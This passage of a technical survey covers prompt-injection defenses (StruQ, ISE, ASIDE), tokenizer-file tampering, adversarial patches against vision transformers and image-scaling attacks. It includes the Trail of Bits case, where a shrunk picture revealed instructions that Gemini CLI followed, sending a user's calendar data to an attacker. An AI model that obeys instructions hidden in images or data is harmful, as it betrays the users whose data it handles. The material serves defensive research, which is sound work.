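| Optimized using the model's internals | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

StruQ barely affected the models' usefulness. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Llama's win rate went from 67.2% to 67.6% and Mistral's from 80.0% to 78.7%. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that StruQ isn't fully secure. It was much less effective against injections tailored to the task, which were unlike its training examples.

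### Instructional Segment Embedding: a role for every token

StruQ's markers appear only at the borders between instructions and data, so a long document contains very few of them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, put the role into every token instead. Their method, ISE, learns one list of numbers for each of four roles: system, user, data and the model's own output. It adds the matching list to each token's embedding:

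input to the first layer = token embedding + role embedding

The same word therefore enters the network as different numbers depending on whether it comes from a user's request or a web page. The software assigns the role, so an attacker can't change it by typing text. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, the method adds only 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 numbers to a model that has billions of them.

Fine-tuning trains the role embeddings along with the rest of the model. When Llama 2 13B was trained on ordinary requests, it resisted 50.6% of prompt injections with special tokens alone and 66.4% with ISE as well. When the training included attacks, both versions resisted more than 99% of similar ones. When injected text appeared at both the beginning and the end of the data, a placement not covered in training, ISE raised resistance from 82.9% to 90.3%. AlpacaEval scores changed by at most 1.5 points.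 Wu and colleagues note that ISE offers limited protection against attackers who adapt to it.

### ASIDE: rotating the data

ASIDE, which Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, introduced, also marks every token but adds no learned numbers. It leaves the embeddings of instructions alone and rotates those of data by 90 degrees. The software divides each embedding into pairs of numbers and changes each pair as follows:

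(a, b) → (−b, a)

For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The two pairs are at right angles, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, and they have the same length. Rotation also preserves the distances between data tokens, so words with similar embeddings still have similar ones afterwards.

The researchers fine-tuned six base models on about 52,000 ordinary requests, with no examples of attacks. For comparison, they also trained versions without the rotation. These versions had special tokens around the instructions and data, plus a written explanation of which was which. The table shows the average success rate of injections hidden in data.

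| Test | Special tokens and explanation | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Attacks from StruQ | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| Attacks from StruQ, changed positions | 45% | 36% |

The averages hide large differences between models. All six improved on the BIPIA text test. In the last row, nearly all of the improvement came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. The other four changed by less than 5 points, and one of them got worse.

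Usefulness stayed about the same, except that Mistral did worse on one of two measures. The rotation itself evidently helped. An ASIDE model followed injected text almost twice as often when the researchers gave that text unrotated embeddings.

Zverev and colleagues also tested ISE and found it hardly better than special tokens. In Wu and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 13B, ISE lowered the success rate of the StruQ attacks from 49% to 34%, but in Zverev and colleagues' tests the rate fell only from 45% to 44%. The written explanation may have made the comparison version harder to beat. Linear probes suggest another reason for ISE's weaker results. They separated instructions from data perfectly in the first layer of an ISE model, but in later layers they did little better than with special tokens. ASIDE kept instructions and data more distinct throughout.

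### Learned habits or enforced boundaries?

Chen and colleagues compare StruQ to the way databases solved a similar problem, by accepting commands and data separately. The comparison is limited because a database doesn't execute what arrives as data, whereas a neural network processes both parts with the same calculations. A tokenizer can guarantee which tokens a web page produces, but not how the model responds to them. Critics can therefore object that the model's response to role markers is learned, and that a new attack may break it.

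The strongest evidence for this objection comes from Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They put identical text under different role markers and trained probes to recognize the role from a model's internal numbers. When they applied the probes to real conversations, text written in the style of a user still registered as 76% to 88% "user" when the markers labeled it as tool output. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the commands that registered least as user text succeeded 2% of the time, while those that registered most succeeded 70% of the time.

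Training a model on role conflicts doesn't always teach it to distinguish the roles. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rank roles and then told it to ignore its restrictions. It refused 99.8% of the time when this instruction came from the user and 99.2% of the time when it came from the system message, even though the system message had the authority to lift the restrictions. Before the fine-tuning, it refused 100% and 74% of the time, respectively. The model had apparently learned to reject a suspicious phrase whatever its source.

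Models also fail to follow the intended priority when the roles are clear. In *Control Illusion* (2025), the prompts stated which instruction should take priority, yet the best model followed it in only 63.8% of simple conflicts. OpenAI found that gpt-oss was worse than o4-mini at stopping users from overriding system messages, but couldn't fully explain why.

Special tokens still influence models. When Zhan and colleagues changed only the encoding of forged markers, most of the models they tested followed the attack far less often. This is compatible with the results of Ye and colleagues, because a model can use both style and markers to identify a speaker. The results for Qwen3 8B show that the balance between the two can differ between models, and can even depend on whether a model reasons.

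Another approach is to strengthen the role signal. Wang and colleagues suggest leaving a gap in the numbers that encode token positions, so the user's text starts far from the system message. They report that this made models rely less on shortcuts such as treating whatever comes first as the instruction. ISE and ASIDE go further by marking every token in a way that no text can reproduce.

Even a perfect role signal would prevent only some failures to follow the right instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes how a reasoning model can overlook an instruction, choose the wrong one to follow, or choose correctly and then fail to act on its choice. Better encoding helps mainly when the model mistakes the source of an instruction.

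These defenses therefore offer no guarantees, as the objection says, but they are still worth having because they block many attacks with little overhead. The experiments with ISE and ASIDE tested only single exchanges with fairly small models, so their value for an agent that reads many web pages is unknown. Zverev and colleagues suggest combining ASIDE with controls outside the model that limit what untrusted data can influence.

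### Protecting the tokenizer file

All of these defenses rely on a tokenizer that nobody has tampered with. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* explains how someone who can edit the tokenizer's file could change a model's input without changing its weights. In the tokenizer of one BERT model, "deny" has the token ID 9772 and "allow" has 3499. If an attacker assigns 3499 to both words, "deny all unauthorized users" reaches the model as "allow all unauthorized users". A similar change on the output side could make the software print "allow" when the model generated the token for "deny".

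The file is plain text, so it is much easier to edit than the model's weights, and many models may share it. An attacker needs permission to change the original file or the copy that the application loads. NVIDIA recommends tracking versions of the file and checking its integrity when the application runs, since checking only the stored original would miss a swapped copy. It also recommends logging the token numbers, because the text alone might show nothing wrong.

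## How cutting images into patches affects what vision models see

Images have no vocabulary, so the main choice for a vision model's designers is patch size. Smaller patches give the model finer units, but also many more of them to compare with one another.

### What smaller patches cost

Halving the side of a patch quadruples the number of patches and multiplies the number of pairs of patches by 16. In *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of network on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labeled photographs, with patches from 16 pixels wide down to a single pixel. One, DeiT, is an ordinary Vision Transformer, which compares all pairs of patches. The other, Adventurer, passes information along the sequence instead, so its computation grows only in proportion to the sequence's length. The table gives the hours one pass through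 the photographs takes on one A100 graphics processor, for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Patch side | Tokens | Pairs | DeiT, hours | Adventurer, hours | Adventurer, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 196 | 38,000 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 82.6% |
| 8 | 784 | 615,000 | 1.86 | 1.76 | 83.9% |
| 4 | 3,136 | 9.8 million | 9.79 | 6.86 | 84.3% |
| 2 | 12,544 | 157 million | 80 | 27 | 84.5% |
| 1 | 50,176 | 2.5 billion | 968 | 115 | 84.6% |

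The transformer took about 2,700 times longer to train on single pixels than on 16-pixel patches. Training time grew far less than the number of token pairs to compare, which rose 65,000-fold, because much of a transformer's work grows only with the number of tokens. Comparing pairs takes up most of the computation once the sequence is long, and the last halving of patch width alone, from two pixels to one, made DeiT 12 times slower.

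Each halving of the patch size raised accuracy, but the first added 1.3 points and the last only 0.1. Smaller images gained much more. A 64-by-64-pixel image yields only 16 tokens when cut into 16-pixel patches. At that image size, DeiT's accuracy rose from 68.2% with 16-pixel patches to 76.9% with 8-pixel patches and 81.3% with single-pixel patches.

If a model can process more tokens, using larger pictures may help more than using smaller patches. Adventurer scored 0.4 points higher with 16-pixel patches on 448-pixel pictures than with 8-pixel patches on 224-pixel pictures, although both give 784 tokens. The average ImageNet photograph measures about 490 by 430 pixels, so shrinking it to 224 removes detail that smaller patches can't recover.

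### Do models need patches at all?

*An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) showed that a transformer can learn from single pixels, with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbors. On CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images, a small transformer classified 86.4% correctly with single pixels and 83.7% with 2-by-2-pixel patches. Single pixels also gave better results than patches for recognizing flowers, estimating depth and generating images.

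They suggest that researchers had missed this because smaller patches help only when the picture stays the same size. If the number of tokens stays fixed instead, smaller patches force the picture to shrink, and accuracy falls because the model receives less of the picture.

If a model groups pixels, the groups have to consist of neighbors. When Nguyen and colleagues rearranged almost all the pixels in every image the same way before cutting 16-pixel patches, accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 82.8% to 57.6%. Removing all information about where the patches were lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. They conclude that patches are a useful shortcut that trades quality for efficiency, and the efficiency figures support this.

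It is less clear why patches lower quality. Wang and colleagues blame irreversible loss of information. As a check, they lengthened the sequence by interpolating between the tokens of 16-pixel patches, which adds tokens but no detail, and accuracy rose by at most 0.2 points. So length alone doesn't explain the gains. But a base-sized Vision Transformer uses 768 numbers per token, as many as a 16-pixel patch has color values, so nothing forces it to discard any. Detail may survive in the token and simply be harder for the later layers to use. (Tiny models, with 192 numbers per token, do have to drop something.)

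Smaller patches don't always improve accuracy. *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* (2026) tested medical images. On one dataset, accuracy rose from 50% with a single 224-pixel patch to 76% with 56-pixel patches. Shrinking the patches further made little difference, and accuracy peaked at 78% with 4-pixel patches before falling slightly at smaller sizes. On another dataset, accuracy kept rising as the patches shrank to single pixels, from 50% to 81%.

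I would not choose large patches to help a vision model cope with noise on the evidence of *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025). Kim, Kawano and colleagues tested 1,174 models on ImageNet with and without random noise and report that larger patches help, as might be expected, since averaging over more pixels cancels more noise. However, they measure how many places a model climbs in the ranking when noise is added, and a model near the bottom has more room to climb. In one matched set of transformers, noise reduced accuracy from 85.8% to 73.5% with 8-pixel patches, from 84.5% to 71.2% with 16-pixel patches and from 80.7% to 65.3% with 32-pixel patches. The 32-pixel model climbed 327 places and the 8-pixel model 27, yet the 8-pixel model lost the fewest percentage points and was still the most accurate. Other sets in the study show little difference in points lost.

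### Corrupted patches and hostile ones

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, tested what happens when only some patches of a picture change, whereas random noise changes the whole picture. They compared transformers with ResNets, convolutional networks that slide small filters across the picture instead of cutting it into separate patches. Earlier comparisons hadn't separated the effects of a network's design from those of its training, so they paired models of similar size and trained both in exactly the same way.

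They changed patches in two ways. For natural corruption, they applied noise, blur and similar damage at the highest standard level. For the adversarial version, a program with full access to the model adjusted a patch's pixels until the model made a mistake. The table shows the fooling rate, which is the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

| Change | ResNet50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
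| 32 of 196 patches corrupted | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96 patches corrupted | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| All 196 patches corrupted | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1 adversarial patch | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 adversarial patches | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4 adversarial patches | 87.2% | 100% |

The transformer coped better with natural damage and much worse with deliberate changes. Gu and colleagues trace both results to attention. In each layer, a patch's new numbers are a weighted average over all the patches, and the model computes the weights from scores:

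weight of patch j = e^(score of j / T) / sum over all patches of e^(score / T)

T, the temperature, is normally 1. If all 196 patches have a score of 0, each gets a weight of 0.5%. A damaged patch with a low score gets almost no weight, so the model ignores it. But if an attacker raises one patch's score to 8, that patch gets 94% of the weight, leaving 6% for the other 195. Setting T to 2 reduces its share to 22%. Gu and colleagues found that a higher temperature made the transformers harder to fool, with little loss of accuracy on normal pictures.

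The direct measurements of attention provide weaker support. The most influential pixel lay inside the adversarial patch in 8.3% of cases for DeiT-small and 0.17% for ResNet50. That difference is large, but for both models the most influential pixel was outside the patch in over 90% of cases. Attention maps can also contain artifacts.

MLP-Mixer provides better evidence because it cuts pictures into the same patches but has no attention. A single adversarial patch fooled it 31% of the time, about as often as ResNet50. So cutting a picture into patches doesn't by itself make a model easy to fool. Swin, a transformer whose attention covers only a small window, also did about as well as the convolutional networks.

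### Moving a hostile patch off the grid

In these tests, the adversarial patch lined up exactly with one of the model's own patches. When Gu and colleagues placed it at random, so that it covered parts of several patches, the fooling rate for DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. Moving a finished adversarial patch weakened the attack far more. For the smaller DeiT-tiny, the fooling rate was 2.5% after a shift of one pixel, compared with 29% after a shift of exactly 16 pixels, which lined the patch up with the grid again.

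Attackers can overcome the protection the grid offers, though. Shao (2023, *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*) trained patches that work at any position on any picture and make the model output a class the attacker chose. These patches have to be larger. Against a standard Vision Transformer, a 48-pixel patch succeeded 6.7% of the time, a 64-pixel patch 69.6%, and an 80-pixel patch, which covers about an eighth of the picture, 97.1%. Printed copies also worked in photographs. The 48-pixel patch fooled Swin 59.5% of the time, so Swin's resistance to one small patch didn't extend to this attack.

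Gu and colleagues' figures probably also understate the danger of small patches. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (*Give Me Your Attention*, 2022) found that the usual search for adversarial pixels makes little use of the attention weights, because in typical transformers the signal that guides the search is about 20 times weaker for the weights than for the content they multiply. Attacks that directly targeted the scores used to compute those weights reduced the accuracy of some Vision Transformers to 0% by changing 0.5% of the picture.

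Lovisotto and colleagues also explain how one patch can attract so much attention. Each patch produces a *query* and a *key*, and the model matches each patch's query against the other patches' keys to set how much attention it gives them. In trained models, the queries can form a tight cluster far from the keys. Moving a single key toward that cluster makes it the best match for nearly every query.

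Newer models remain vulnerable. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) tested four transformers trained to tell whether a picture contains a person. Adversarial patches with simulated fabric creases made the models miss people in 40% to 99.97% of cases, and DINOv3, the newest model, missed them in 65%. The most resistant model had trained on more pictures than an otherwise similar one that failed 66% of the time. But the patches covered 30% to 60% of the picture, so they may have worked partly by covering the person.

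Convolutional networks aren't a safe alternative to transformers. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that adding random noise to a picture that already had an adversarial patch reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to between 1.6% and 3.4%, while two transformers kept much of the accuracy they had with the patch alone. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that transformers handle natural damage better than convolutional networks do.

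Most proposed defenses try to stop a single patch from dominating. *PatchGuard* (2025) found that transformers were less vulnerable on medical scans where their attention was spread over more patches. Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, instead filter out suspicious regions. Their model classified 79.8% of normal ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 46.3% when four adversarial patches each covered 1% of the picture, which still beats earlier defenses.

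### From patches to a chatbot's visual tokens

A chatbot that accepts pictures is a *vision-language model*. It has a vision encoder, usually a Vision Transformer, and a connecting part that converts the encoder's output into visual tokens for the language model. A photograph of a document can have millions of pixels, so developers need to limit the number of tokens.

*DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) describes three common designs for encoding images. Some models run two encoders side by side, which requires preparing every picture twice. InternVL 2.0 cuts a large picture into small tiles and encodes each separately, so the picture ends up in many fragments. Qwen2-VL encodes the whole picture at roughly its original size, which takes a lot of memory.

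DeepSeek-OCR, a model for reading documents, combines several of these ideas. It cuts a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image into 4,096 patches, processes them in small windows, and compresses them into 256 visual tokens. For very large pages, it adds tiles of 640 by 640 pixels, at 100 tokens each. A newspaper page split into six tiles plus one overview takes 6 × 100 + 256 = 856 tokens. A page three-quarters as wide as it is tall fills only 192 of the 256 tokens, and the rest are wasted on padding.

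### Grids that fit the patches too well

The patch grid can cause errors in counting. Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size*, showed models a square grid of colored cells and asked how many cells there were per side. People can answer this easily. The models' accuracy dropped sharply whenever the cells, after any resizing, were a whole number of patches wide:

cell width = k × patch width, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

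At these widths, every border between cells falls between two patches, so each patch contains only one color and no edge. If the cells are slightly wider, many patches contain part of a border, and the model can count again. The drops came at multiples of 14 pixels for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.5, and at multiples of 16 for GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-VL. GPT-4o showed the pattern only after the researchers accounted for how it resizes images.

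Hu and colleagues aptly compare this to counting the r's in "strawberry". A red patch beside a blue one still implies a border, but the model has to infer it by comparing tokens. The test also separates encoding from reasoning unusually well. The same question is no harder when the cells are a few pixels wider, so a difference in reasoning can't explain the drops. Claude 4.5 had the same blind spots as Claude 3.7, even though it reasons better.

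### When the encoder has the answer and the model doesn't

Other visual errors arise after the encoder. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a picture of a grid of colored cells and a number for each color, and asked them to write out the grid as numbers. Every picture was 512 by 512 pixels. With three colors, guessing gets about 33% of the cells right.

| Grid | GPT-5-mini, whole grid | GPT-5-mini, cells | Gemini 3 Flash, whole grid | Gemini 3 Flash, cells |
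|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 97% | 99.9% | 99% | 100% |
| 9 × 9 | 0% | 66% | 97% | 100% |
| 12 × 12 | 0% | 42% | 70% | 99% |
| 20 × 20 | 0% | 34% | 0% | 88% |

To find where the errors arise, Zhang and colleagues took the vision encoders out of two open models, InternVL3.5 8B and Qwen3-VL 8B, and trained a small network to read the grid from each encoder's output. The network read every cell of a 32 by 32 grid correctly. The complete Qwen model got 35% of cells right on a 12 by 12 grid, which is close to guessing.

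This doesn't prove that the language model is the cause. Unlike the complete models, the small network had been trained on the task. It also read the encoder's output before the connecting part compressed it, so some detail could be lost in compression. Reading the tokens after compression would show whether that happens.

Two other results do point to the language model. Qwen3-VL 32B has the same type of encoder as the 8B version but a larger language model, and it got 62% of the cells right on the 12 by 12 grid. In both open models, accuracy generally declined from left to right and from top to bottom, the order in which they write the numbers. The models seem to lose track of which cell they are on, much as models miscount a long row of a's.

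The encoder sets the limit on denser grids. With 64 by 64 cells, each 16-pixel patch contains four cells, and the small network read only 55% of the cells from Qwen's encoder and 69% from InternVL's. The network did better when cells fitted neatly inside patches. This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, but the tasks differ. Naming a cell's color is easiest when a patch contains nothing else, while counting cells depends on seeing their borders.

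A larger encoder doesn't reliably solve the problem. InternVL3.5 38B's encoder is about 20 times the size of the 14B version's and preserved more detail, but the complete model got 40% of cells right on the 12 by 12 grid, compared with 46% for the 14B version. Training the encoder together with a language model helped more. On 32 by 32 grids, the small network could read 75% of cells from Qwen's encoder before this training and 100% after it.

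Both studies predate the leading models of late 2026, so the exact limits have probably changed. Models of similar age can also differ a lot, as the gap between GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash shows. Tables, forms and screenshots are the practical cases to test, because one misread cell can matter there.

### Throwing away visual tokens

Some systems save computation by discarding visual tokens that look unimportant. *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026) tested how this affects accuracy on questions about which objects a picture contains. The researchers kept between 100% and 10% of the tokens and used both clean and slightly altered pictures. The fewer tokens they kept, the more the alterations reduced accuracy. They attribute this mainly to the ranking that decides which tokens stay, since a small change to the picture can push an important token below the cutoff.

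Compressing image tokens can cause failures that testing the model without compression would miss. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) studies pictures that cause errors only when a system compresses its tokens. It lists attacks on the token ranking and methods that choose tokens with safety in mind. A developer that adds compression after safety testing should repeat the tests.

### Reading text from pictures

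Visual tokens can also replace text tokens. Wei and colleagues built DeepSeek-OCR to test whether a picture of a page could take up less of a language model's input than the text on it. They define the compression ratio as follows:

compression ratio = text tokens on the page / visual tokens used

A page with 1,000 text tokens that takes 100 visual tokens has a ratio of 10. The model then has to write out the page's text.

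| Compression ratio | Text reproduced correctly |
|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | over 96% |
| 10 to 12 | about 90% |
| about 20 | about 60% |

Such ratios are possible because a text token carries little information. Choosing one entry from a vocabulary of 131,072 takes 17 bits. A visual token is a long list of numbers that doesn't have to match any vocabulary entry, so it can represent several words at once. The saving applies only to the language model, because the encoder must first process thousands of patches.

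In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the text DeepSeek-OCR reads and how much it guesses. They made pictures of ordinary pages, then of pages whose text was harder to guess. The table shows the share of text the model got right with three different numbers of visual tokens.

| Text on the page | 64 tokens | 100 tokens | 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
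| Ordinary | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Key words replaced with absurd ones | 77% | 92% | 97% |
| Letters shuffled in 10% of words | 77% | 87% | 94% |
| Random letters | 20% | 42% | 62% |

With few tokens, the model often wrote a likely word instead of the one on the page. It turned "Squeaker" into "Square" and corrected "ayreadl" to "already". Liang and colleagues conclude that most of its accuracy at high compression comes from guessing. That is somewhat unfair, because every good text compression method relies on language being predictable, and random letters are hard for all of them. But the model missed 38% of the random text with 256 tokens. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system that finds and recognizes text in separate steps, got 90% right, so the letters were legible. Qwen2.5-VL 7B lost 51 points on random letters, which suggests that guessing is common in models that convert images directly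 to text.

This hardly matters for a novel, but it matters a lot for a password, a serial number or a misspelled name in a contract, because the wrong answer looks plausible and nothing marks it as a guess.

Liang and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-OCR failed on texts of 8,000 to 10,500 tokens, and suggest that compressing text into images could make long documents harder to handle. But the model may instead have failed because Wei and colleagues trained it on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so it was never trained to produce text that long.

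Giving a model text as images would avoid several of the tokenizer problems described so far. Image input needs no vocabulary, so it has no glitch tokens and no unfair splits between languages, and a typo changes a few pixels instead of a word's whole token sequence. However, the model still writes its answers in ordinary tokens, and it may not refuse a request in an image that it would refuse as text. Images also would not reliably make spelling easier for the model to see, since DeepSeek-OCR can replace the letters on the page with more likely ones.

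## What resizing, filtering and sensor processing do before the model sees anything

Before a vision model cuts a picture into patches, other software has usually decoded the file and shrunk the picture. Speech and sensor readings go through similar steps. People look at the original photograph or listen to the original recording but rarely check the processed version the model receives, which is sometimes very different.

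### Shrinking a picture

Suppose a program shrinks a photograph from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224, a fourfold reduction in each direction. The simplest method, *nearest neighbor*, copies one pixel from each 4 by 4 block and discards the other 15. The small picture contains 50,176 of the original 802,816 pixels.

If exactly those 50,176 pixels are black in an otherwise white picture, the small version is solid black. To a person, the full-size picture looks like slightly dirty white paper, because only one pixel in 16 is dark. Averaging each block would give a brightness of (15 × 255 + 0)/16 ≈ 239 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is close to what the person sees.

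This effect is called *aliasing*. When a program samples a fine pattern at points too far apart, the samples can form a different pattern. Aliasing also happens by accident. If a vertical telephone wire in the photograph is one pixel wide, nearest neighbor has a three in four chance of dropping it. Averaging always keeps the wire, but at a quarter of its contrast.

Other methods combine several pixels into each new one. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out a limit on how much of the picture a method uses. For a square picture it is:

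share of pixels used ≤ (window width / shrink factor)²

The window is the group of neighboring pixels that the method combines. The table applies the formula to the software that Quiring and colleagues examined. OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow are widely used free programs.

| Method | Window width | Largest share used, fourfold | Largest share used, eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 1 | 6% | 2% |
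| Bilinear (OpenCV, TensorFlow) | 2 | 25% | 6% |
| Bicubic (OpenCV, TensorFlow) | 4 | 100% | 25% |
| Bilinear (Pillow) | 2 × shrink factor | 100% | 100% |
| Area averaging | shrink factor | 100% | 100% |

Two programs can use the same name for quite different methods. Pillow widens its bilinear window as the shrink factor grows, while the other two keep theirs at two pixels. Even a method that uses every pixel may give those at the edge of the window almost no weight, whereas area averaging weights all the pixels in the window equally.

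### Pictures made to change when they shrink

Anyone who knows which pixels a program uses to shrink an image can alter only those, so that a person sees one picture at full size and the model receives another. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) introduced this attack and showed that it caused obvious errors in commercial image services from Microsoft, Baidu, Tencent and Aliyun, even though the companies kept the details of their image processing secret.

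Unlike the adversarial patches of the previous section, the attack exploits the resizing step rather than a weakness in the neural network. If a picture of a cat shrinks to a picture of a dog, a network that outputs "dog" has classified its input correctly, so better training wouldn't help.

In 2020, Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on VGG19, an older image classifier that accepts only 224 by 224 pixels. With nearly every resizing method, the shrunken picture got the label the attacker wanted. The exception was Pillow's bilinear method, where the attack succeeded 87% of the time. The attack also has to escape notice at full size, so the researchers showed altered pictures to 36 people. Most missed the change when the attack targeted OpenCV or TensorFlow and the picture shrank more than fivefold. They always spotted it with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, because the attacker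 had to alter so many pixels that the hidden picture showed through.

The defense that requires the least computation is therefore to resize with area averaging, or with any Pillow method except nearest neighbor. Quiring and colleagues also proposed a filter that finds the pixels the resizing method will use and replaces each with the median of its neighbors. An attacker would have to change about half the pixels in each neighborhood to control the result. The computation the filter needs grows with the square of the shrink factor, which could matter in a real-time system.

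A service can also try to detect altered pictures. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) introduced methods for pictures altered all over and for pictures altered in one small area. Quiring and colleagues had argued that detection alone isn't enough, because a system still has to handle the pictures it rejects.

### Hidden instructions in Google's products

For classifiers, the worst outcome was a wrong label. A chatbot can read words in a picture and act on them, so an attacker can use the same trick to deliver a prompt injection. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this in August 2025 in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. In the main example, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant for developers. The software shrank the picture, which revealed written instructions, and Gemini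 followed them, sending data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address.

Trail of Bits also got the technique to work on Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. Vertex AI Studio showed users the full-size picture instead of the smaller one the model received, so even a careful user would have seen nothing wrong.

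The theft depended on permissions as well as the resized picture. Gemini CLI had access to the calendar through Zapier, a service that connects applications, and the default configuration for Zapier approved every action without asking the user. A confirmation step would have given the user a chance to notice an unexpected email. Trail of Bits showed that the attack was possible on these products but did not report how often it succeeded.

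Trail of Bits recommended that services limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a service must shrink an image, it should show the user the version the model will receive. However, a strict size limit would exclude many ordinary phone photos, and a preview doesn't help when an agent collects images from web pages with nobody watching. To guard against prompt injection of every kind, the company most strongly recommended that text in an image never be able to trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

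Google's published changes since then concern permissions. In April 2026 it fixed a separate flaw in Gemini CLI. According to The Hacker News (2026), the tool's automatic approval mode had ignored the user's list of permitted actions and run everything, including system commands. The new version applies the list. GitLab's advisory *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) describes the update as tightening both tool approval and the rules for which folders to trust. The update could limit the damage from a hidden instruction, but it doesn't stop a picture from changing when it is shrunk.

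Google (2025) described its general defenses against prompt injection in June 2025, two months before the demonstration. For example, when Gemini detects malicious instructions in a file, it can withhold its answer and show the user a security notice. Such a defense works only if it checks the version of the picture that reaches the model.

### Is better resizing enough?

Quiring and colleagues considered area averaging a strong protection, but Trail of Bits advises against relying on any particular resizing method. The disagreement matters because switching resizing methods is easier than redesigning how an agent gets permission to act.

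Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, provide evidence for the second view. They made 300 pictures of textures such as woven fabric and dense leaves, each containing a written instruction. They counted an attack as successful if the model didn't report the text at 512 by 512 pixels but did after the picture was shrunk. The table shows the results for four commercial models.

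| Model | 64 × 64 pixels | 128 × 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 63% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54% | 7% |

In a separate test on a small open model, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without area averaging and 67% with it, and a median filter did no better. The text in these pictures seems to consist of broad light and dark shapes that fine texture obscures at full size, so it probably doesn't depend on a few specially chosen pixels. Averaging removes the texture and keeps the shapes. Good resizing software can prevent aliasing, but it can't guarantee that a picture means the same thing at every size.

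The danger from this second kind of picture looks small for now. Average success fell to 6.9% at 224 by 224 pixels and 5.6% at 336 by 336. Few services would shrink a picture to 64 pixels before asking a model to read it, and Zhao and colleagues call that setting a stress test. They also put the pictures on web pages that two AI agents visited. The agents detected the hidden text far more often than with baseline pictures, but took a harmful action in only 4.0% and 3.7% of cases, compared with 2.3% and 1.7% respectively for the baseline. If each agent saw all 300 pictures, the difference is five or six cases per agent, which could be chance.

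Zhao and colleagues' defense, ScaleGuard, compares the text a model finds in the full-size picture with the text it finds in nine smaller versions. It rejects the picture if words appear consistently in the smaller versions but not in the full-size one. ScaleGuard reduced the attack success rate from 61% to 24%, and from 43% to 15% when the attacker adapted to the defense. It rejected none of the 70 harmless pictures in the first test, though a sample that small can't rule out a false alarm rate of about 4%.

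The size of the measured threat also depended heavily on what counted as reading the text. With a stricter judge, the first attack succeeded only 16% of the time without the defense and 6% with it, so the defense still reduced the success rate. ScaleGuard has to process ten versions of every picture, and Zhao and colleagues didn't measure the delay.

### When training and deployment use different software

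A model can receive the wrong pixels even without an attacker. A JPEG file stores a compressed description of an image, and a program called a decoder calculates the pixels from it. According to *RobustMQ* (2023), decoders implement one step of this calculation differently, so the same file gives slightly different colors in Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg. Resizing then adds further differences.

Developers often train a model with one set of programs and deploy it with another, for example when they move it from a research computer to a phone or a camera. *SysNoise* (2023) reports that switching to a different image decoder after training lowers accuracy. It also identifies resizing and color conversion as sources of trouble. Many hardware decoders use a different color format from the red, green and blue values that most networks are trained on, and the conversion between them isn't exact.

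Resizing is probably the easiest of these steps to get badly wrong. When Pillow's bilinear method shrinks an image fourfold, every original pixel can affect the result. With OpenCV's, at least three-quarters of the pixels have no effect. If a model is trained on images resized with Pillow but deployed with OpenCV, thin lines and small print may look broken in ways that were absent from its training data. Both programs call the method "bilinear", so a developer could read the settings and find no mismatch.

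*Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) measured such effects separately by preparing versions of ImageNet with three decoders and six resizing methods, and changing only one of the two in each comparison. It saved the finished pixels instead of new JPEG files, which would have needed decoding again. *RobustMQ* extended the tests to seven resizing methods and to models whose numbers are rounded to save memory, which developers often use on small devices.

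This work mostly concerns image classifiers and other specialized networks, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a current general-purpose model loses when its pictures come from a different decoder. Large models have trained on pictures from many sources, which may make them more tolerant. A developer can guard against such a loss by shipping the exact preprocessing code with the model and comparing the final pixel values on a few test pictures.

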